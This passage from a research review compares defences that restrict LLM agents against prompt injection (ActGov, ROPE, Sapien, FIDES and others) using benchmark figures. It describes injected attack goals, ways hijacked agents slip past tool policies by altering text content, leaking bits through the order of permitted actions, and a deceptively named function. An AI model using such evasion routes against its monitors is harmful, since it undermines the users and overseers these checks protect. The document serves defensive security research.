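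4. People review the rules, which then stay fixed.

With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the agent completed 60.0% of AgentDyn's tasks under ActGov and 76.7% without a defence. It lost less with the other three models, dropping 3.3 points with both MiniMax-M2.5 and GPT-4o-mini and nothing with Qwen3.6-flash. Attacks succeeded in at most 0.7% of cases.

The researchers then swapped the policies between benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro completed without attacks.

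| Defence | AgentDyn | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 87.8 |
| ActGov, policies from the same benchmark | 60.0 | 75.5 |
| ActGov, policies from the other benchmark | 10.0 | 22.4 |
| DRIFT | 30.0 | 79.6 |
| Progent | 21.7 | 81.6 |

With ActGov policies learned on AgentDojo, the agent completed 10.0% of AgentDyn's tasks, fewer than with DRIFT or Progent. ActGov's lead over those systems on AgentDyn therefore depends on learning policies from AgentDyn, which the other systems did not do.

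In the reverse swap, policies learned on AgentDyn cut the score on AgentDojo from 87.8% to 22.4%, even though AgentDojo's tasks are short and mostly predictable. The agent could have foreseen the steps from the request, but a restriction can fail even on a routine task if whoever wrote the rules had not prepared for it, as happened here.

### The effort behind a good score

ActGov's rules show what that preparation involves. The instructions to the drafting model forbade exceptions for individual tasks, and each rule applies to more than one task. But the rules use facts such as whether a GitHub invitation link is genuine, whether a discount link belongs to the current task, and whether a GitHub account check is in progress. These facts match obstacles built into the AgentDyn benchmark. A policy learned on AgentDojo has rules for Slack channels and hotel reservations instead.

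For the main results, GPT-5.5 drafted and revised the rules over ten rounds with human review, and the researchers adjusted its instructions as it worked. In a cheaper version, DeepSeek V4 Pro drafted the rules in five rounds, with half as much training data and no human review. The agent then completed 53.3% of the tasks, and 50.0% when the data was halved again. The choice of drafting model mattered more, as the same agent completed 31.7% and 28.3% under rules written by two other models.

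Even the 60.0% may overstate success on new tasks in the same applications. Zhang and colleagues split the pairings of tasks and attacks into training and test halves, but did not split the tasks themselves. Each AgentDyn task belongs to nine or ten pairings, so almost every task probably had some in the training half. The reported scores without attacks are all multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests that the test covered all 60 tasks. If so, the test reused tasks that had helped shape the policies.

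A published utility loss of, say, 5 points reflects both the defence and the work of fitting it to the benchmark. Someone who deploys the defence elsewhere has to repeat that work or accept a larger loss, and papers seldom report how many hours it took.

### Rules that survived the move

A defence developed on AgentDojo can carry over to AgentDyn. In *EvoSafeHarness*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a language model repeatedly rewrite the instructions and checking code around an agent on AgentDojo, keeping the versions that combined high task success with few successful attacks. They then ran the result unchanged on AgentDyn. With this defence, agents completed 75.0% of the tasks, averaged over three 2026 models, and no attack succeeded. Without a defence, they completed 73.3%.

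One reason may be that a separate reviewing model, which never sees the benchmark's tasks, rejects any rule that would stop working if somebody renamed a file or reworded an instruction. When the researchers removed this reviewer in experiments on another benchmark, the new versions did as well or better on the development tasks, but their combined score for utility and security on unseen tasks fell by an average of 19.5 points.

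The restrictions may have caused losses that the 75.0% doesn't show, because gains on other tasks may have offset them. In one task, the unrestricted agent put a shirt in the basket and stopped to ask for confirmation, while the protected agent completed the purchase that the user had already requested. New instructions can produce that kind of gain without any restriction. The comparison with older defences is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers tested their own adapted versions, which scored 38.9% for DRIFT, 9.7% for Progent and 0% for CaMeL.

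Before the agent starts, ROPE has a language model read the request and decide which sources may supply each sensitive value, such as a recipient or a payment account. ROPE doesn't try to predict the agent's steps, so the agent can read anything and act in any order. In the task with the shared document, the request names Lily, so ROPE accepts an address that appears in an email the mail system has authenticated as hers. An attacker can claim to be Lily in an email, but ROPE checks the authenticated sender instead.

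GPT-4o-mini completed 36.7% of AgentDyn's tasks with ROPE, 18.3% with DRIFT and 46.7% with no protection. With ROPE, attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time. A much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, set ROPE's rules for each request and had drafted the default rules for each suite's tools, which the researchers reviewed. ROPE also needs services that reliably record who wrote what. If the right value appears only in an ordinary web page, or the agent has to calculate it, a rule that requires a trusted source will block the call.

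### Judging a new task in advance

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts requests by how much they leave to outside content. A fully specified request, such as a change of address, names the action and all its details. A parameter-open request, such as paying the bill in a file, names the action but leaves a detail to be found. An action-open request, such as "do all the tasks on my to-do list", leaves even the action to outside content.

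The wording of a request may not show every step the task needs, though. *ROPE* classifies 16 of AgentDyn's 20 shopping tasks as fully specified, compared with 2 of the 20 GitHub tasks. Yet GPT-4o completed only 15% of the shopping tasks with DRIFT and none with Tool Filter or Progent, compared with 50% without a defence. The user had said exactly what to buy, but the shop added steps that weren't in the request. Designers therefore need to know how the services behave as well as what users ask for.

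When a task's steps and the values they use are both predictable, a fixed plan or a short allowlist should reduce task success only slightly. If only the values are unknown, it is safer to restrict where they can come from than to guess what they will be. Averaged over four models, agents completed 44.2% of AgentDyn's parameter-open tasks with ROPE and 24.2% with DRIFT.

Some steps can't be predicted in a particular run but are familiar enough that a designer can write a rule for them in advance. For example, an online purchase may require a login code. ActGov's rule for account checks limits the agent to a channel specific to the check when one is available, rather than letting it read the whole inbox.

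Action-open requests are the hardest because no rule drawn from the request can determine which action is right. Someone has to either decide whether to trust the author of the to-do list or approve the steps as they come up. Even without restrictions, three of AgentDyn's eight action-open tasks were not completed by any of the four models in the *ROPE* experiments.

For a mixture of tasks, the designer can make a rough estimate. If a share *q* of the tasks needs replanning, the expected utility cost is

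(1 − *q*) × (cost on predictable tasks) + *q* × (cost on unpredictable tasks).

In Zhang and colleagues' tests with DeepSeek V4 Pro, Progent lowered task success by about 6 points on AgentDojo and 55 on AgentDyn. If the first figure is the loss on predictable tasks and the second the loss on unpredictable ones, Progent would lower success by about 11 points if a tenth of the tasks needed replanning and 31 if half did. That share, *q*, can be measured from an unrestricted agent's logs as the fraction of successful runs that include a necessary call nobody would have listed after reading only the request.

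## Whether every useful interface can be bypassed

Restricting an agent's interface would be pointless if a hijacked agent could bypass every useful interface. Tiffany and colleagues tested this most directly by assuming that an attacker fully controlled the agent and checking what Sapien's policies would still let it do. The policies ruled out 93% to 95% of attacks on AgentDojo's short tasks. On Toolathlon's longer tasks, where the attacks used the same tools as the task, they ruled out 65%. Most of the remaining attacks worked by changing what a text said, which cannot be checked with a fixed rule.

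### Three versions of the claim

The suspicion that every useful interface can be bypassed can mean at least three things. The weakest version is that every useful interface permits some harmful sequence of actions. A single useful interface that permits none would refute this, but showing that would require ruling out harm in every sequence the interface allows. Failed attacks are not enough, however many there are, because an untried one might work.

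*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface simple enough to check completely. A customer service agent answers each request by choosing one of a few fixed actions, such as fetching a link to the customer's last order or pointing to the settings page for changing a password. The results never go back to the model. An attacker who took over the model could only choose from the same list, so the worst outcome is that the customer gets the wrong link.

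If a wrong link counts as a harm, the claim that every useful interface can be bypassed becomes almost empty, because a hijacked agent can always refuse to work and no limit on its actions will make it finish. It can also leak information through the order of its permitted actions. An agent that may read ten files in any order can choose among 3,628,800 orders, enough to send nearly 22 bits to anyone who can see the log. Tiffany and colleagues exclude both refusals and hidden signals from what Sapien tries to prevent.

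A stronger claim is that every useful interface permits most harmful action sequences. A policy would refute this claim if it ruled out more than half of a fair list of attacks while the agent still completed most of the tasks it could do without restrictions, though the result depends heavily on who writes the list.

The boldest claim is that making an interface safer always reduces its usefulness by as much as it reduces harm. A single change that makes an agent safer and no less useful would refute it. If every safety improvement makes the agent somewhat less useful, whether the claim holds depends on how many completed tasks one prevented attack is worth.

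### A test that assumes a hijacked agent

Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien against an attacker with nearly every advantage except control of the policy. The agent proposes whatever calls the attacker wants, and any language model that checks text during the task gives the answer the attacker needs. If Sapien fills a gap in its policy using text that the attacker could have written, the test treats the gap as permission to call any tool. Model calls work normally only when they write the initial policy or fill a gap using text that the attacker could not have written or altered.

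AgentDojo supplied 949 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal. Toolathlon has no attacker goals, so the researchers wrote one or two for each of its 108 tasks, 212 in all. Each goal targets the tools and data its task uses. In one task, the agent works out a walking route across a campus, and the attacker wants the route to pass through dangerous construction zones. In another, the agent compiles interview feedback, and the attacker wants a rejected candidate to appear as a strong hire.

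The researchers decided each case as follows:

1. If the policy forbids a tool that the attack cannot do without, the attack fails.
2. If the policy allows the benchmark's own example of the attack, the attack succeeds. Only AgentDojo has such examples.
3. An attacking agent that runs on Gemini 3.8 Flash reads the policy and searches for a sequence of calls that reaches the goal. If it finds one, the attack succeeds.
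4. The researchers judge any remaining cases by hand.

The table shows the percentage of attacks that each kind of policy ruled out. The Toolathlon columns cover 40 attacks on 20 of the tasks.

| Model | AgentDojo, allowlist | AgentDojo, Sapien | Toolathlon, allowlist | Toolathlon, Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.4 | 93.4 | 30.0 | 67.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.8 | 94.8 | 22.5 | 85.0 |
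| Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.8 | 95.2 | 30.0 | 62.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7 | 93.2 | 35.0 | 77.5 |

Of the 212 Toolathlon attacks, the allowlist ruled out 32.4%, while Sapien ruled out 137 (64.6%) and left 75 open. The researchers tested these attacks only with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Allowlists did much worse on Toolathlon because they can stop an attack only if it needs a tool that the task does not.

Sapien's results contradict the claim that a useful interface permits most attacks, at least for these lists, because its agents completed nearly as many tasks as unrestricted ones. The claim does hold for allowlists on Toolathlon, which left about two thirds of the attacks open. Chance is an unlikely explanation for a figure that far above half. Two attacks on the same task may tend to succeed or fail together, but even if the 212 attacks were only as informative as 108 independent ones, the 95% interval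 would run from about 56% to 74%.

It is harder to tell from the percentages how many tasks are exposed. Each task has at most two attack goals, so the 75 open attacks are spread across between 38 and 75 of the 108 tasks. In at least a third of the tasks, then, a hijacked agent could do something harmful that the researchers had thought of. A longer list of goals would probably expose more tasks. It therefore remains possible that every policy loose enough for this kind of work permits some harm.

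### Attacks that change what a text says

Tiffany and colleagues sorted the attacks that Sapien left open by what had made them possible:

| Cause | AgentDojo | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|
| The harm depends on the meaning of text | 82.1% | 84% |
| The policy leaves reading tools unrestricted | 16.1% | – |
| The policy is looser than it needed to be | 1.8% | 16% |

The AgentDojo percentages correspond to 183, 36 and 4 of the 223 open attacks across the four models. The Toolathlon percentages are consistent with 63 and 12 of the 75.

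The campus route example shows why a fixed rule can't stop attacks that change only the content of an allowed action. A policy can require the agent to write one file called `route.txt` and nothing else. The attacker wants a different route in the same file, and the agent writes it with the same call. A rule could tell the two routes apart only if it already contained the correct one, and then the user would not need the agent.

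Fixed plans have the same weakness, because an injection can still change the text that a planned step sends. Foerster and colleagues showed that untrusted content can also influence which permitted branch a fixed plan takes.

A language model can check whether a text matches its source, and Sapien used about one such check per Toolathlon task. The test assumes that the attacker fools every check, so the checks earn no credit. Some would probably work against an ordinary attacker, so Sapien may protect better in practice than 64.6% suggests.

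Some attacks in this group succeed because the user asks the agent to follow instructions in a document that the attacker can edit. More generally, Ma and colleagues found with *AutoDojo* that vague requests are harder to protect than precise ones.

One AgentDojo goal, getting the agent to output a particular sentence, accounts for 80 (36%) of the open attacks. It requires no tool call, so no policy on tools can prevent it. Eighty is the number expected if the goal belongs to the travel setting and succeeded on all 20 travel tasks with all four models. Without this goal, Sapien would have ruled out between 95% and 97% of the attacks.

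The other causes need different remedies. Sapien's policies often leave reading tools unrestricted so that the agent can explore. They therefore allow attacks that aim to make the agent visit a certain web address. A stricter policy would block the visit but could also make the agent less useful by stopping tasks that need pages nobody had anticipated.

Policies that are too loose are mistakes that can be corrected without reducing task success. One policy restricted which scheduled payment the agent could edit but not who would receive the money. Another used the wrong name for a parameter, which left the real parameter unrestricted. Software could catch that error by comparing the policy with the tool's description. Closing all 12 gaps left by loose policies on Toolathlon would raise the number of attacks ruled out from 137 to 149, or 70% of the total.

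### Why a rule can check a payment but not a program

Sapien's results depend on tools whose arguments show what a call will do. Consider these two calls:

```
send_money(recipient="Acme", amount=250)
run_python(source="exec(open('job.txt').read())")
```

A rule checks the payment by comparing a name and a number with trusted values. The second call runs whatever code `job.txt` contains at that moment, so the harmful part need not appear in the call itself.

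Even a checker with access to the whole program could not always work out what the program might do. Rice's theorem shows that no method can answer such questions correctly for every program. The checker could reject any program it can't analyse, but it would then reject many legitimate programs too.

Tiffany and colleagues expect Sapien to work best with narrow tools. AgentDojo has no general-purpose tools, and Python was banned in the Toolathlon runs, so the 64.6% was measured on an interface that had already lost its most flexible tool. If a policy allowed arbitrary Python with access to the same accounts and files, a hijacked agent could probably carry out most of the attacks.

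Agents often do best with the tools that are hardest to check, which is strong evidence for the suspicion that every useful interface can be bypassed. Mak and colleagues found in office experiments that agents with a shell outscored agents with a typed catalogue of tools by 5 to 25 points. They recommend a shell where designers can isolate the programs it runs, and programmatic tool calling where security or compliance requires a fixed catalogue.

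Isolation only partly protects office work. A sandbox can protect the computer that runs the programs, but an agent that updates the company's records needs access to them, and a hijacked agent has the same access.

Some flexible tools are easier to check than a shell. One is the single function for sending web requests in the ServiceNow experiments, which did about as well as a shell. Tiffany and colleagues suggest that future work could derive narrow tools from general ones. If designers did this for the actions agents most often take in a shell, agents might keep much of their task success while using tools that a monitor can check.

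### Zero successful attacks under label checks

Costa and colleagues report that no attack on AgentDojo succeeded when FIDES checked information-flow labels. With GPT-4o, FIDES's task completion rate was 34 percentage points lower than that of an unprotected agent. The absence of successful attacks does not mean that a hijacked agent could do no harm, so it does not refute even the most modest version of the claim that every useful interface can be bypassed.

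AgentDojo itself counted some successes. It recorded three against FIDES, all in the Slack setting. Against an ordinary agent with label checks, it recorded 11 in travel and 7 in Slack. Costa and colleagues reviewed the recorded successes and excluded all of these. They give three reasons for such exclusions:

- The software had blocked the harmful call, but AgentDojo counted the attempt.
- The policy allowed the action, such as creating a calendar event with no participants, or posting information to a Slack channel whose members were all allowed to see it.
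- The attack changed only the text of the agent's answer, for example by making it praise a particular travel destination.

Excluding blocked calls is right, because nothing happened. With the other exclusions, the zero means only that no attack broke the policy, and some attacks may still have done harm. A false recommendation can cost a traveller money even if the agent never makes a forbidden call. Costa and colleagues note that the recommendation would still carry an untrusted label, so an application could warn the user or withhold it. They also expect that allowing only text from trusted sources could make the agent much less useful.

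The attacks came from a finite list and used a single style of injection, in which the attacker knows the agent's tools and plants instructions for calling them. Better wording would not get a forbidden payment past a correct label, because the check does not depend on how persuasive the text is. But an attacker could choose a new goal that the policy allows, and testing a finite list of attacks cannot rule that out.

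Labels also protect against a narrower threat than the one in Sapien's test. Tiffany and colleagues point out that label systems approve any action that untrusted data has not influenced, so these systems would not stop an agent that does something harmful on its own or one whose weights somebody has altered. The zero for FIDES is therefore not comparable with the 5% to 7% of attacks that Sapien did not block on AgentDojo.

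*NOMOS* (2026), which describes a system that compiles written policies into checks on tool calls, shows how far a benchmark's count of successful attacks can differ from what an agent did. With a Llama model as the agent, AgentDojo counted 10.5% of the Slack attacks as successful, but the agent had made no malicious call that changed anything. In banking, the benchmark missed injected payments that went to known payees instead of the attacker. It also missed nine workspace cases where the agent deleted something on the attacker's orders. In one travel case, the agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named, and the written policy did not forbid this.

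Formally proving a monitor correct would not solve this problem. *Agenra* (2026) presents a monitor whose core functions have formal proofs. It is meant to block calls that violate the policy, even when the agent proposes them deliberately, but it can't enforce a rule that nobody wrote. It can also follow its rules correctly and still approve the wrong address if an attacker takes over the directory it uses to look up addresses.

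Firm guarantees are more realistic for one well-defined kind of harm. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) is about keeping the customers of a shared system out of each other's data. This separation must hold even if the attacker chooses every tool call and argument, can forge requests to the tool server, and holds a valid account with limited access. It therefore can't depend on the model resisting injection. Even with such a guarantee, a hijacked agent could still misuse data that its own user is allowed to access.

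### Whether safety always costs as much usefulness

On the full Toolathlon benchmark, Sapien ruled out twice as many attacks as an allowlist did, and agents using it completed more tasks. Making agents safer therefore doesn't always make them less useful. However, the average task took 102 seconds longer with Sapien, which matters when a user is waiting for the result.

Defences that offer similar protection can also differ greatly in how much they reduce task success. In the *AutoDojo* tests with GPT-4o-mini, attacks that adapted to the defence succeeded 6.4% of the time against DRIFT and 7.7% against Progent. DRIFT lowered task success by 18 percentage points, whereas Progent lowered it by at most 7.

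Comparing a restricted agent with an unrestricted one requires a common scale for tasks and attacks. Suppose attackers hijack the agent in a share *h* of its tasks, and each successful attack does as much harm as *D* completed tasks do good. A restriction that rules out a share *r* of attacks and lowers task success by *c* is then worthwhile if

*h* × *r* × *D* > *c*.

For Sapien on the full Toolathlon benchmark, *r* is 0.646 and *c* is at most about 0.04. If one successful attack cancels out the value of ten tasks, Sapien is worth using when attackers hijack more than about 0.6% of tasks. If an attack cancels out the value of only one task, the threshold is about 6%.

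This calculation assumes that attackers choose their goals without knowing the policy. An attacker who knew the policy would pick a goal it left open. The 75 open attacks belong to between 38 and 75 tasks, so such an attacker would fail on only 33 to 70 of the 108 tasks, and *r* would be between 0.31 and 0.65. In the worst case, the threshold for the more harmful attacks would rise from 0.6% to 1.3% of tasks.

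### Giving up arbitrary tasks

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees as long as the agents and their defences rely on models as weak as current ones. They therefore propose building agents for particular jobs and giving up the ability to do arbitrary tasks. Once an agent has read untrusted input, the design must make it impossible for that input to trigger an action with harmful side effects.

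For example, an agent might have to find this month's invoices in a set of files and email them to the accounting department. In the proposed design, a separate model reads each file and can only answer yes or no to whether it is an invoice. The system collects the files marked yes, and another model writes and sends the email. A malicious file can still pass as an invoice and reach accounting, but the attacker could have achieved the same thing by submitting a real invoice.

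Sapien instead keeps the agent general and narrows the policy for each request. The AgentDojo results suggest that this can work well when the request specifies most of the details. They do not refute Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, whose doubt is about guarantees, because a policy that blocks 95% of the tested attacks still leaves some that an attacker could use.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue from ten worked examples instead of experiments, so they don't measure how much task success a specialised agent loses. In one example, a coding agent can see outside documentation only as a formal list of functions, with names of at most 30 characters. The agent is less useful without the explanations and sample code. Willison (2025), in a blog post named after the paper, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, questions whether even this is safe. An attacker could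 name a function `run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance`, after a shell command that deletes files, and the model might act on the name. Willison still considers it realistic for agents to give up the ability to do arbitrary tasks, though he admits that the trade-off is not popular.

### What the hijacked-agent test takes for granted

Sapien's security results hold only if the model that writes the policy can be trusted. Injections normally can't reach that model. But Tiffany and colleagues also want Sapien to withstand attackers who alter the agent's weights, and in each of their runs the same model wrote the policy and did the task. An attacker who had altered that model would control both the policy and how the task was done. Defending against such an attack would require a separate, trusted model to write the policies.

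The test also assumes that the request comes from the user, that the tools work as described, and that every call passes through the monitor. A false tool description could mislead even an honest policy writer.

The tests also cover few attacker goals. AgentDojo's 949 pairs reuse about 35 goals, which is why a single sentence about travel could lower Sapien's score by about 2 points. On Toolathlon, the researchers who built the defence also wrote the attacks. They made the test demanding by choosing attacks that use the task's own tools, but an outsider might have thought of goals they missed.

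An attack can't succeed if the policy forbids a tool it needs. When the policy allows every tool the attack needs, the claim that it fails is less certain, because it rests on the search by Gemini 3.8 Flash and the researchers' judgement. A stronger model, or the same model with more time, might find a sequence of calls that Gemini and the researchers missed.
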